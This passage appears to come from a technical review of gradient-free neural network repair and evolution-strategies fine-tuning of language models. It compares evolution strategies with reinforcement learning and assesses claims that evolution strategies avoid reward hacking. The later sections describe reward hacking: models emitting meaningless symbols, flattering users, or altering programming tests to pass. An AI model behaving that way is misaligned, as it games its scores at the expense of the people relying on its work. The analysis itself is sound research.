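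| Invented candidate | Fixed | Kept | L_fail | L_pass | Arachne's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 0 | 200 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 183.1 |
| Partial repair | 3 | 200 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 185.2 |
| Full repair with damage | 5 | 196 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 181.3 |
| No repair, more confidence | 0 | 200 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 186.4 |

For the partial repair, the sum is 4/1.6 + 201/1.1 = 185.2. The function rightly ranks it above the full repair, which breaks four working images. But the highest-scoring candidate repairs nothing and only makes the network slightly more confident about images it already classifies correctly. With 200 passing inputs and five failing ones, the second term is so large that a small change in L_pass can outweigh three repairs.

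### What Arachne fixed and broke

Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing (the Fashion-MNIST dataset) and on two versions of VGG16, a widely used image network. One version recognised German traffic signs, and the other recognised the animals and vehicles in the CIFAR-10 dataset. For most tests they stopped training early so that the networks would make more mistakes. When given one misclassified image to repair, Arachne corrected the error in 20% of runs on clothing, 63% on traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10.

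The repairs also affected images not used in the search. On CIFAR-10, the most common error was classifying a cat as a dog. A repair using five such images reduced this error by 27.5% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, largely by moving the boundary between the two classes. Among the 10,000 test images, it corrected the classification of about 90 cats but caused 51 dogs to be misclassified. Across all ten classes, it corrected 106 errors and introduced 98. On clothing images, repair corrected 67 errors and introduced 89.

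Retraining on the same small set of images changed far more predictions than Arachne did. On CIFAR-10 it corrected 549 test images and broke 452 that had been classified correctly. Sohn and colleagues conclude that Arachne's repairs are more focused, and they did affect fewer images. But Arachne broke more images for each one it fixed than retraining did (0.92 against 0.82 on CIFAR-10, and 1.33 against 0.87 on clothing images).

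Small losses in accuracy also add up over repeated repairs. In another test, Arachne tried to repair 20 new failures one after another in a fully trained CIFAR-10 network, and succeeded 15 times. No successful repair broke any of its 200 passing inputs, yet accuracy fell from 100% to 98.9% on the training images and from 72.3% to 70.0% on separate validation images. An average repair therefore broke about 0.07% of the training images, or 0.15 of an image in a sample of 200, so a check of that size was unlikely to detect the damage.

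### The ranking needs a gradient

Only Arachne's second stage is gradient-free. Step 2, in the first stage, computes the same gradients as ordinary training, but only for the last layer, which takes little compute. Arachne is therefore no evidence that search can repair a classifier when no gradient is available. The repair also depends on the ranking. When Sohn and colleagues picked the same number of weights from the last layer at random, the swarm repaired nothing.

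A swarm is less useful in the second stage than it might seem. The output scores are linear functions of the last layer's weights, so the usual cross-entropy loss is convex in those weights and has no false optima for a swarm to escape. Gradient descent on the same five weights would move directly towards the lowest loss. The swarm's advantage is that it can optimise the counts of fixed and kept images, which have no useful gradient. Sohn and colleagues did not compare the swarm with gradient descent on the selected weights, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

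### CARE: choosing neurons by causal effect

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, removed the gradient from the first stage as well. Their tool, CARE, ranks whole neurons. It fixes a neuron's output x at a value β, runs sampled inputs through the network and averages a measure y that depends on the fault:

attribution of the neuron = E[y | do(x = β)]

The "do" means the tool sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. For fairness, y is the difference between the predictions for two people who differ only in a protected feature, such as gender. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes the network assign any image to the attacker's chosen class, and in that case y is the score of that class. For a safety rule, y is the score of the desired output.

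CARE then runs a swarm of 20 particles on the weights of the top 10% of neurons. The swarm tries to lower

(1 − α) · (rate of unwanted behaviour) + α · (1 − accuracy)

where α sets the importance of accuracy. Both stages need only forward runs of the network. (As printed, the algorithm could not start. Every particle begins at the original weights with zero velocity, so it already sits on its own best point and the swarm's best point, and the update never moves it. The actual program presumably scatters the particles first.)

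Sun, Sun and colleagues repaired three kinds of fault. The safety tests used networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision.

| Property | Networks | Effect on the fault | Effect on other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Three, with 139–146 neurons, for income, credit and bank data | Gap between groups reduced by 28–99%, 62% on average | Accuracy down by 0–3.2 points |
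| Backdoors | Three image classifiers with 31,610–107,595 neurons | Attack success reduced from over 98% to about 1% or less | Accuracy between 0.4 points lower and 0.6 higher |
| Safety rules | Three ACAS Xu networks with 305 neurons | Violations on 10,000 known counterexamples reduced from 100% to at most 0.65% | No loss on 10,000 inputs that were correct before |

The backdoor results do not show how a repaired network would respond to the real trigger on new images. Sun, Sun and colleagues assumed that the defender does not know the trigger, so they reconstructed it from the network and measured attack success with the reconstruction. They also scored the candidates on the same test images they used for the final measurement.

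### Searching all the weights or a chosen few

Sun, Sun and colleagues also ran the swarm on every weight, and on the same number of neurons, chosen instead by gradient or at random. The table shows their average results for each property, with the percentage points of accuracy lost in brackets.

| Weights searched | Fairness gap removed | Backdoor success removed | Safety violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
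| CARE's choice | 62% (1.5) | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| All | 68% (20.1) | 36% | 74% |
| Chosen by gradient | 74% (17.8) | 27% | 36% |
| Chosen at random | 74% (11.8) | 6% | 24% |

The other choices of which weights to search narrowed the fairness gap slightly more but made the classifier far less accurate. In the worst case, searching all the weights lowered accuracy by 42 points. A network can get a perfect fairness score by giving everyone the same answer, so the score means little unless the network stays accurate.

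On backdoors and safety rules, searching all the weights worked better than searching a badly chosen tenth of them. A smaller search space therefore helps only if it contains a good repair. The all-weights search was given no more time than CARE's search and had not converged when it stopped. The experiment shows that 20 particles cannot cleanly repair a whole network within a few minutes, but not what a larger population or a different method could do. The annealing search for the underwater vehicle, for example, changed all 1,185 weights at every step and repaired most of the failing regions.

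### Keeping regressions down

Arachne ranks weights using only failing images, so it can select weights on which many passing images depend. Changing those weights can cause regressions, which are inputs that worked before a repair and fail after it. *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto et al., 2022) uses the training history to avoid such weights. It compares the network after its last pass through the training data with the version one pass earlier, and finds the images that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right. It selects weights that changed a lot during the last pass and strongly affect the images that went wrong, but leaves out those that strongly affect the images that became right. It measures these effects by gradient and forward impact, as Arachne does.

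NeuRecover also replaces the counts in the fitness function with shares, and adds a factor α for the importance of passing inputs:

fitness = (N_fixed/N_failing + 1)/(L_fail + 1) + α · (N_kept/N_passing + 1)/(L_pass + 1)

NeuRecover's change to the fitness function mattered far more than its use of training history. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, its repairs caused an average of 3.8% of the images that had been classified correctly to be misclassified. This rose to 4.0% when NeuRecover ignored how much the weights had changed, 5.4% when it did not spare the weights behind recent improvements, and 15.6% when it used Arachne's fitness function.

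NeuRecover limits new failures but also makes fewer repairs. On the cat-for-dog error in VGG16, NeuRecover fixed 4.6% of the errors and broke 0.5% of the working images, while Arachne fixed 33% and broke 3.7%. Retraining with the failing images added fixed 17% and broke 4.9%, but it also corrected enough other errors to raise overall accuracy by 1.2 points. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points with NeuRecover and fell by 1.0 with Arachne. When any error counted as a target, retraining fixed more errors and reached higher accuracy than NeuRecover in all nine combinations, while NeuRecover broke fewer images in six. Tokui and colleagues therefore recommend NeuRecover where engineers must investigate every new failure, and retraining where they can tolerate some regressions.

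Some users want no regressions at all. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2023), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, describe an attempt at the technology company Fujitsu to meet this demand. One version of their fitness function is

fitness = N_fixed/N_failing + α · N_kept/N_passing + β · (L_fail before repair)/(L_fail after repair)

An optional rule sets the whole score to zero if even one sampled passing input breaks. (The report prints the loss ratio upside down, which would reward a rising loss, but its text describes the form given here.) Applied to the invented candidates from above, the newer functions produce different winners:

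| Invented candidate | NeuRecover, α = 1 | Fujitsu's zero rule, α = 8, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 2.15 | 8.25 |
| Partial repair | 2.82 | 9.43 |
| Full repair with damage | 3.59 | 0 |
| No repair, more confidence | 2.19 | 8.25 |

NeuRecover's function gives little credit for confidence alone, but it scores the full repair above the partial one even though the full repair breaks four working images. With only five failing images, each one counts for a fifth of its term, while each passing image counts for a two-hundredth. Only the zero rule ranks the partial repair first. However, it gives the same score to a candidate that breaks one image as to one that breaks a hundred, so the score can't guide the search back toward candidates that break none. Perhaps for this reason, half the particles start from the original weights.

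Nakagawa and colleagues worked with a 28-layer network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes, trained on part of a set of 10,186 images. They tried 66 settings, ten times each, and changed between 16 and 309 weights in the settings they describe. The company had not recorded the training history, so they used a simplified version of NeuRecover that spares weights important to images the network already classified correctly.

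For partly hidden cars, Nakagawa and colleagues kept overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid regressions on individual images. For front and back views, they found a setting with a high α and no zero rule that caused no regressions, but accuracy rose only slightly. A third test simulated a change in the data after deployment by making front and back views rare in training and common later. Here the zero rule prevented regressions, but accuracy rose even less. When they required no regressions on both the training and the test images, they often got only one repair or none, and some settings left the weights almost unchanged. They also searched for good settings by hand and highlighted the results with the fewest regressions, so a fresh set of images would probably show more.

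Doubling the number of passing images in the fitness function, from 500 to 1,000, led to more regressions. The function uses shares of images rather than counts, so with α = 6 the penalty for each broken image fell from 0.012 to 0.006. Under the zero rule, extra images would make the test stricter instead.

### Comparison with provable and gradient-based repair

Provable methods calculate new weights that are guaranteed to satisfy a specification. PRDNN, one of the best known, repairs a single layer by solving a linear programme. On the ACAS Xu networks, Sun, Sun and colleagues found that it removed 97.4% of the sampled violations, slightly fewer than CARE's 99.6%. It also broke fewer of the inputs that had worked before the repair, 0.01% against CARE's 0.15%. NNRepair, another solver-based tool, did much worse than CARE on backdoors. It reduced attack success by only 19.3% and accuracy by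 5.9%, while CARE reduced them by 99.9% and 1.5%.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, repeated the test on the same aircraft networks, which have 13,350 weights each. Their tool runs a swarm search on the ten neurons whose outputs differ most between failing and passing inputs. It removed every sampled violation in about 17 seconds per network without causing any sampled passing input to fail, while CARE needed 198 to 370 seconds. PRDNN could repair only the output layer of one network because it hung on the other layers, and it hung completely on another network.

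Liang and colleagues also tested a gradient method that gives each failing input a new target, taken from the nearest correct outputs, and retrains the whole network. It too got every test input right on all three networks, in 1.3, 87 and 175 seconds. The swarm was faster on two of them, but the repair did not require it. The swarm has a clearer advantage over the provable methods, since it works with any activation function, while PRDNN only works with those made of straight segments. However, it lacks their guarantee. Even if 10,000 samples show no violation, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

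*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent comparison for gradient-free repair. Its tool, SHARPEN, estimates how much each layer and neuron contributes to the fault, then repairs the selected neurons with CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that learns which weights should change together. On VGG13, a smaller relative of VGG16, it reduced backdoor success by 98.7% and accuracy by 0.95%. It also reduced the success of adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool a network, by 95% on VGG13 and 99.8% on another network, with accuracy losses below 1%. On the same task, a method that repairs influential neurons by gradient descent lost up to 14% of accuracy, and APRNN, a provable method, lost up to 34%.

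Two features of the design favour SHARPEN. It finds the neurons behind a backdoor by comparing the infected network with the clean version from before the attack, but an owner who still has the clean version could use that instead. For the adversarial images, Sun, Chen and colleagues made all the attacks against the original network and divided them into a repair set and a test set. They made no new attacks against the repaired network, so an attacker who adapts to the repair might still succeed.

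### Transformers and the largest networks

*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) describes repairing trained models through their weights as increasingly popular. Some tools still use particle swarms, including *FairFLRep* (2025), a tool for fairness faults. In *RepTran*, Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a vision transformer, an image classifier with the same basic architecture as a language model. They combined Arachne's ranking with a score for how differently each neuron behaves on images the model classifies correctly and incorrectly. They then searched 472 of the 4.7 million weights in the last block's feed-forward layers using differential evolution, which builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. A later version of Arachne also uses this method.

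On 18 sets of errors, RepTran fixed 74.7% of the targeted errors in unseen images, compared with 17.1% for Arachne and 8.3% for a search over 472 random weights. It broke 1.5% of the images that the classifier had previously labeled correctly, compared with 0.2% for each of the other methods. Ishimoto and colleagues consider this trade-off reasonable, but the percentages refer to groups of very different sizes. In the most successful case, RepTran fixed 20 of 21 targeted errors in the test set and broke about 80 of roughly 9,100 correctly labeled images. In the worst case, it fixed about 12 of 13 errors and broke roughly 490 images. RepTran may also have fixed other errors, which the break rate does not count.

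The damage comes from the fitness function, which, like NeuRecover's, uses shares of the failing and passing images and multiplies the failing share by ten. With about 20 failing images and thousands of passing ones, fixing a single failing image can outweigh breaking thousands of passing ones. An engineer may want this trade when one error is far more dangerous than the rest, such as misreading stop signs, an example that practitioners from more than ten companies gave Tokui and colleagues. For an ordinary error, breaking 80 images to fix 20 makes the classifier worse.

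The largest network in these studies is probably the VGG16 that Sun, Chen and colleagues repaired in about three minutes. CARE took almost 11 hours on the same task. A standard VGG16 with ten output classes has about 134 million weights, over 100,000 times as many as the underwater vehicle's controller. The vision transformer has about 86 million. The searches have not grown in the same way. Arachne changed about five weights, the Fujitsu team up to 309, and Ishimoto and colleagues at most 944, all fewer than the annealing search changed in the vehicle's controller.

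## Fine-tuning whole language models with evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) can also change every weight of a large language model at once. Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab in San Francisco, first reported this in September 2025 for models with billions of weights. In their tests, ES beat reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task and seemed less prone to reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. They added stronger baselines and harder tasks in a February 2026 version and presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML later that year.

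### Fitting the search into memory

Until then, many researchers believed that ES stopped working at a few million weights. Salimans and colleagues showed in 2017 that it could rival reinforcement learning in games and control tasks, but they needed populations of 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. In 2019, Vemula, Sun and Bagnell found that the difficulty of exploring in weight space grows with the square of the number of weights. By that rule, going from 4 million weights to 7 billion makes the search about 3 million times harder. Researchers who tried evolutionary search on language models therefore often restricted it to a small set of weights, such as 325 in the last layer or up to 1,600 in an added module.

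Qiu and colleagues use the basic ES loop described earlier, with a population of only 30. The first obstacle is memory. For a model with 7 billion weights, the noise for 30 copies is a list of 210 billion numbers, which would fill about 420 gigabytes at two bytes each. They store 30 random seeds instead and score each copy as follows:

1. Reset the random number generator to the copy's seed. Generate the noise for one layer, add it directly to that layer's weights, and go on to the next layer.
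2. Have the altered model answer the training questions, always choosing the most probable next token, and record its score.
3. Reset the generator to the same seed, generate the same noise again and subtract it layer by layer, which restores the original weights.

After scoring all 30 copies, the program regenerates each copy's noise to make the usual ES update. Each processor only needs memory for the model and the noise of a single layer. In practice, the random number generator restarts at every layer, so layers of the same shape receive the same noise. In preliminary tests, fully independent noise did not perform significantly differently.

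Qiu and colleagues left out several refinements from the 2017 version, including ranked scores and mirrored pairs of perturbations. These omissions may have made little difference. Ba, Zheng and colleagues found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) that mirrored pairs brought no benefit on school mathematics problems. The two copies of the model soon write different texts, so the difference between their scores is no less noisy. Normalising the scores, however, clearly helped.

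Normalisation also gives every update about the same length. With the main experiment's settings (σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005), each weight moves by roughly α/√30, or 0.00009, whether the 30 scores differ a lot or hardly at all. ES therefore keeps moving the weights after the score has stopped improving, which can damage other abilities.

A different approach generates the noise from fewer random numbers. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, build the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million, and many copies of the model can run in one batch. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that at this width the shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the variance of the update, under a simplified model of the score. They tested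 an improved version in fourteen settings, with models of up to 14 billion weights. ES uses little memory, but *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard ES often needs many GPU-hours, which means long waits for anyone with few processors.

### The Countdown results

In the Countdown task, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues trained on 200 problems and tested on 2,000 others. ES scored 30 × 200 = 6,000 responses in each of its 500 rounds, or 3 million in total. Each reinforcement learning run also stopped after 3 million responses.

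The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. The first GRPO column gives the better result from two group sizes in a small open-source implementation. The next two columns come from the February 2026 version, which added runs with VERL, a widely used training library. Dr. GRPO is a variant that changes how GRPO normalises scores and response lengths.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, small implementation | GRPO, VERL | Dr. GRPO, VERL | ES |
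|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

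ES used the same settings on all seven models and came first on each, but its lead depends heavily on the baseline. On Qwen2.5 3B, ES led the small implementation by 28 points but Dr. GRPO by only 17. On the 0.5B model, GRPO seemed unable to learn the task until a change of library and settings raised it from 0.5% to 13%, almost level with ES. The stronger baselines may still be too weak, because Qiu and colleagues describe only one standard configuration for each VERL method, whereas they tried four settings per model for the older implementations.

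Comparing ES with GRPO by number of responses favours GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, because the count leaves out the computation GRPO uses for backpropagation. When Ba and colleagues matched the two by computation, they gave ES 32 copies of the model for every eight GRPO responses.

### Mathematics and puzzles

Qiu and colleagues used ES to train a 7B model on competition math problems and compared it with three published models trained by reinforcement learning. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model solved 27% of the problems before this training, and three ES-trained versions solved 46–48%. The published models solved 41%, 45% and 50%, so ES was competitive but not the best. They chose which ES versions to report partly by their scores on these same benchmarks, which tends to inflate the reported scores.

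The two puzzle experiments had no reinforcement learning baseline of their own. ARC-AGI asks a model to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. After 1,500 rounds of ES, a 14B model improved from 0.2% to 29.5% on 200 tasks kept out of training. On Sudoku with a 4 × 4 grid, a 3B model improved from about 2% to 69.5% according to the main results, or 66.5% according to the appendix. These gains show that ES can teach a model a task it almost always failed before. In the tractor experiment, by contrast, blind search made no progress when it started from a network of zeros. A pretrained language model already has most of the skills these puzzles need, so small changes to its weights can alter the score.

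### Independent comparisons

Other groups have since repeated the comparison, with mixed results. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared Qiu and colleagues' ES code with GRPO in VERL, also using 200 training examples per task. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. Its lead was much larger on Countdown with Llama 3.2 1B, where GRPO reached 37.6% and ES 15.2%.

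The ES result for that model is close to the 16.8% in the table above, but the GRPO result is more than double the earlier 14.9%. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, both methods did much better than in the original tests, and GRPO gained more, reaching 56.4% against 53.0% for ES. Abdi and colleagues report the best accuracy reached at any point in a run, which raises the figures for both methods. Even so, the Llama result suggests that GRPO can do much better than it did in the original experiments.

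Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found the opposite on a newer model, Qwen3 4B. After 300 rounds, ES led GRPO on Countdown (78.6% against 74.5%), mathematics (74.0% against 68.8%), chemistry and reading comprehension. After 100 rounds, ES led on three of the four tasks but trailed by almost seven points on chemistry. Which method does better therefore depends on the model, the length of training and the quality of the GRPO setup.

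In August 2026, Ba and colleagues measured both the accuracy of single answers and Pass@32, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct. The first three rows below are averages over six benchmarks after training on school mathematics. The last row is an average over four mathematics benchmarks after training on harder problems.

| Model | One answer: untrained | GRPO | ES | 32 answers: untrained | GRPO | ES |
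|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

With equal computation, GRPO gave better single answers than ES on every model, and ES made Qwen2.5 7B slightly worse than it was before fine-tuning. With 32 tries, ES did better than GRPO. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on the kinds of answers that have already earned a reward, so it loses some rarer correct answers, while ES keeps more of them.

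In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models of up to 32 billion weights. On school mathematics, ES typically matched reinforcement learning at two samples and outperformed it with more. Across three mathematics benchmarks, a 7B model trained with ES could solve 84 problems that it couldn't before, but could no longer solve 24 that it had. A published model trained by reinforcement learning gained 52 and lost 106. Hayes and several co-authors also worked on the original ES paper, but Ba and colleagues are a separate group, which makes the finding more credible.

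For safety, a wide range of answers can be a drawback. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a hundred tries, an attacker can ask a hundred times. Training that removes rare answers would then be useful, while ES could preserve the harmful answer along with the variety that helps it in mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics does not show which effect matters more.

The two methods may also work together. Qiu and colleagues list combining them as a next step, using ES to explore and reinforcement learning to exploit what ES finds. Ba and colleagues tried this by giving each method half the training budget. On the DeepSeek model, ES followed by GRPO scored 52.3 with one answer, close to the best single-answer result, and 79.2 with 32 answers, higher than either method alone. On the other three models, the combination scored lower than ES alone with 32 answers.

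### Rewarding short answers

The claim about reward hacking comes from a much smaller experiment. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer briefly, using just two questions. One was the sum 3 + 5, with the reference answer "8". The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the reference answer "No". For a response y and a reference answer s, the reward was

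R = −|length(y) − length(s)|

with length counted in characters. The reward ignores what the response says. Any single character earns full marks for the sum, and any two characters earn full marks for the penguins. (On the premises given, the right answer to the second question is "yes", but for this reward that hardly matters.)

Qiu and colleagues tested the models on eight other short questions, such as what the capital of France is, with 20 responses to each. They also used the KL divergence to measure how far the responses had drifted from the original model's. The KL divergence is zero if two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart. GRPO's objective can include it as a penalty, weighted by a factor β. ES had no such penalty and received no other information about drift.

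The table shows the configurations with an average reward above 0.85, on a scale where 1 is a perfect length and 0 is an error of 2,000 characters. The length error column shows the reward converted back into characters. The ± figures are standard deviations over four runs.

| Method | Reward | Average length error | KL divergence | Hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 266 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
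| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 258 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 178 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 238 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 222 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 162 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

Hacking here means that the model produced short strings of meaningless symbols instead of words. This sometimes happened with GRPO when there was no penalty or a very weak one, and stopped when the penalty was slightly stronger. It never happened with ES, even though ES reached the highest reward. ES also changed the model's responses less for a given reward. At a reward of about 0.88, the KL divergence was 0.27 with ES and 1.38 with GRPO.

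GRPO's learning rate was part of the problem. At the two lowest rates Qiu and colleagues tried, GRPO barely shortened the responses. Reaching the best possible lengths required a high rate and a weak penalty, which together often broke the model. An engineer using GRPO would have to find a setting between these extremes for each new task, whereas ES showed no hacking at any of its three noise levels. ES therefore has a practical advantage even if well-tuned GRPO can avoid the problem.

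ES was also more consistent between runs. Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO's standard deviation was 15.5 times that of ES, but that figure comes from dividing the largest GRPO value in their table by the smallest ES value. Dividing the smallest GRPO value by the largest ES value gives a factor of about five.

The evidence on hacking itself is thin. Qiu and colleagues do not say how many GRPO runs hacked, and they left the hacked models out of the averages, so the table does not show how far those models had drifted. They ran ES four times at each of three noise levels. If none of these twelve runs hacked, the true rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. They also use KL divergence as a stand-in for the accuracy of the short answers, which they do not report, so a brief but wrong answer would not count as hacking.

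A model that drifts little on eight short questions may still drift on other subjects. Hoy and colleagues found a slightly lower KL divergence with ES than with GRPO on Countdown itself, which agrees with the conciseness result. But when they trained one model on several tasks one after another, the mathematics stage shifted its chemistry responses by 0.62 with ES and 0.01 with GRPO.

### Does averaging over neighbours prevent hacking?

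To explain the result, Qiu and colleagues argue that ES raises the average score of a whole neighbourhood of perturbed models, so a single set of weights that hacks the reward is of little use if most of its neighbours score badly. Reinforcement learning instead improves one set of weights, so a hack can succeed even if the slightest change to the weights would break it. Lehman and colleagues found in 2018 that ES produced networks more robust to random changes in their weights than a method that scored a single solution, which gives some support to the first half of this argument. However, those networks had at most about 167,000 weights, and robustness to noise does not necessarily make a model resistant to reward hacking.

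Suppose honest behaviour scores 0.9 and survives any small change to the weights, while a hack scores 1 when it works and 0 when noise breaks it. The average score around the hack is then the share of perturbed copies that still hack. ES favours honest behaviour if this share is below 90% and the hack if it is above. With one weight, the share exceeds 90% if the hack works more than about 1.64σ to either side of its centre. Averaging therefore protects only against fragile hacks, and it favours a robust hack over a fragile honest solution.

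In principle, it is easy to test whether the meaningless symbols were a fragile hack. One could make copies of a model that learned the hack when trained with GRPO, add noise of σ = 0.001 to their weights, and measure how many still produce symbols. If most did, averaging over noisy copies could not explain why ES avoided the symbols. Qiu and colleagues do not report such a test, and they acknowledge that they still need direct evidence for their broader explanation that weight noise smooths a jagged reward.

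They offer a second explanation, based on how each method finds new behaviour. GRPO samples every token at random, so it occasionally produces an odd symbol, receives a high reward for the short response and makes the symbol more likely. In the ES runs, each copy always output its most probable token, so a hack could earn a reward only after a change to the weights had made its tokens the most probable. On this account, ES may never have found the hack. Starting ES from a model that already hacks would help separate the two explanations. Averaging should still push the model away from a fragile hack, while a lack of discovery would no longer protect it.

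The difference matters because many hacks are easy to find. Flattering the user or writing at length may already be among a model's most probable responses, so these hacks would appear in the first round of ES. They also tend to persist after small changes to the weights, as most of a model's ordinary behaviors do. Neither explanation gives a reason to expect ES to avoid them.

The conciseness task is also unusual in that an honest answer can earn the maximum reward, so hacking brings no extra benefit. For the question about France, "Paris" earns the same reward as five random symbols. Reward hacking is more dangerous when cheating scores higher than any honest response, such as when a model can pass a programming test only by altering the test. In such cases, stronger optimisation by any method pushes the model towards the hack.

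The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how too much optimisation raises the score while the real quality falls. This happens in reinforcement learning, in direct training on human preferences, and even when a program generates many responses and selects the highest-scoring one. Such selection changes no weights and uses no gradients, so removing gradients is not enough to prevent hacking. Sun and colleagues' swarm search also gives reason for caution, since it made classifiers fairer but much less accurate when it could change all the weights.

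*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers a harder setting for such tests. It uses small simulated worlds in which the visible reward differs from the real goal and researchers can produce hacking on demand. Capable models settled on a strategy that earned the visible reward before they discovered the safe one, and the study suggests that standard improvements to exploration may not be enough to fix this. ES also starts from the model's existing behavior and changes it gradually, so it could fail in the same way.

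Qiu and colleagues write in their impact statement that because ES is less prone to reward hacking, models fine-tuned with it are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails, and that ES may make it easier to train for ethical behaviour. But the conciseness experiment included no harmful requests, so it could not show whether the guardrails survived. Testing that requires comparing how often the model refuses such requests before and after training.

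## How the cost of search grows with the number of weights

A search over a thousand weights can try a few hundred random changes, and some of them will probably help. Qiu and colleagues found that 30 random changes per round are enough for a language model with billions of weights. This contradicts classical theory, which predicts that the compute a search needs grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, making it impractical for any modern model. Several groups have tried to explain the result, but most of their explanations rest on a property of large models that takes too much compute to measure directly.

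### Almost at right angles to the gradient

Let d be the number of weights. The squared cosine between a random direction and the gradient is 1/d on average, because a direction's squared cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and a random direction has the same average squared cosine with each axis. With 3 billion weights, the typical cosine is about 0.00002. A score-weighted average of N perturbations is closer to the gradient, but its squared cosine is still only about N/d. For N = 30, the cosine is 0.0001 and the angle is 89.994 degrees.

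Such an update still points slightly uphill. The trouble comes from curvature, the rate at which the slope changes along a direction. If g is the gradient and L is the greatest curvature in any direction, a gradient step with learning rate α raises the objective by at least

α‖g‖² − ½·α²·L·‖g‖²

This guaranteed gain is greatest at a learning rate of α = 1/L. The two-point estimate, averaged over N random directions, has the correct mean, so the first term stays the same. But the estimate also has large components perpendicular to the gradient, so its squared length is on average (d + N + 1)/N times that of the gradient. In the worst case, the objective curves down equally steeply in every direction, and the second term grows by this full factor. The learning rate must then shrink by the same factor, and so does the guaranteed gain.

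With 3 billion weights and 30 directions, the search needs 100 million times as many steps as gradient descent, so 500 steps of search would achieve far less than a single gradient step. Using more directions doesn't reduce the total number of evaluations, because doubling the directions halves the number of steps but doubles the evaluations in each.

The standard bounds agree with this calculation. Nesterov and Spokoiny proved in 2017 that random gradient-free methods need at most about d times as many steps as gradient methods. For convex problems with two evaluations per step, Duchi and colleagues showed in 2015 that the error after a given number of steps is up to √d times larger than with gradient methods, and that no such method can do better in the worst case. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so reaching the same error again takes about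 d times as many steps.

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell's *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (2019) compares searching weights with searching actions. Policy gradients search actions, so the number of samples they need depends on the number of action dimensions and the length of the task, but not on the number of weights. Vemula and colleagues conclude that searching actions is better when the weights far outnumber the action dimensions, as they do in a language model. However, the study compares upper bounds on the number of samples, and lower bounds for non-convex problems were still unknown. Searching weights might therefore need a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of weights, but real problems may require far fewer.

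### When sideways movement costs little

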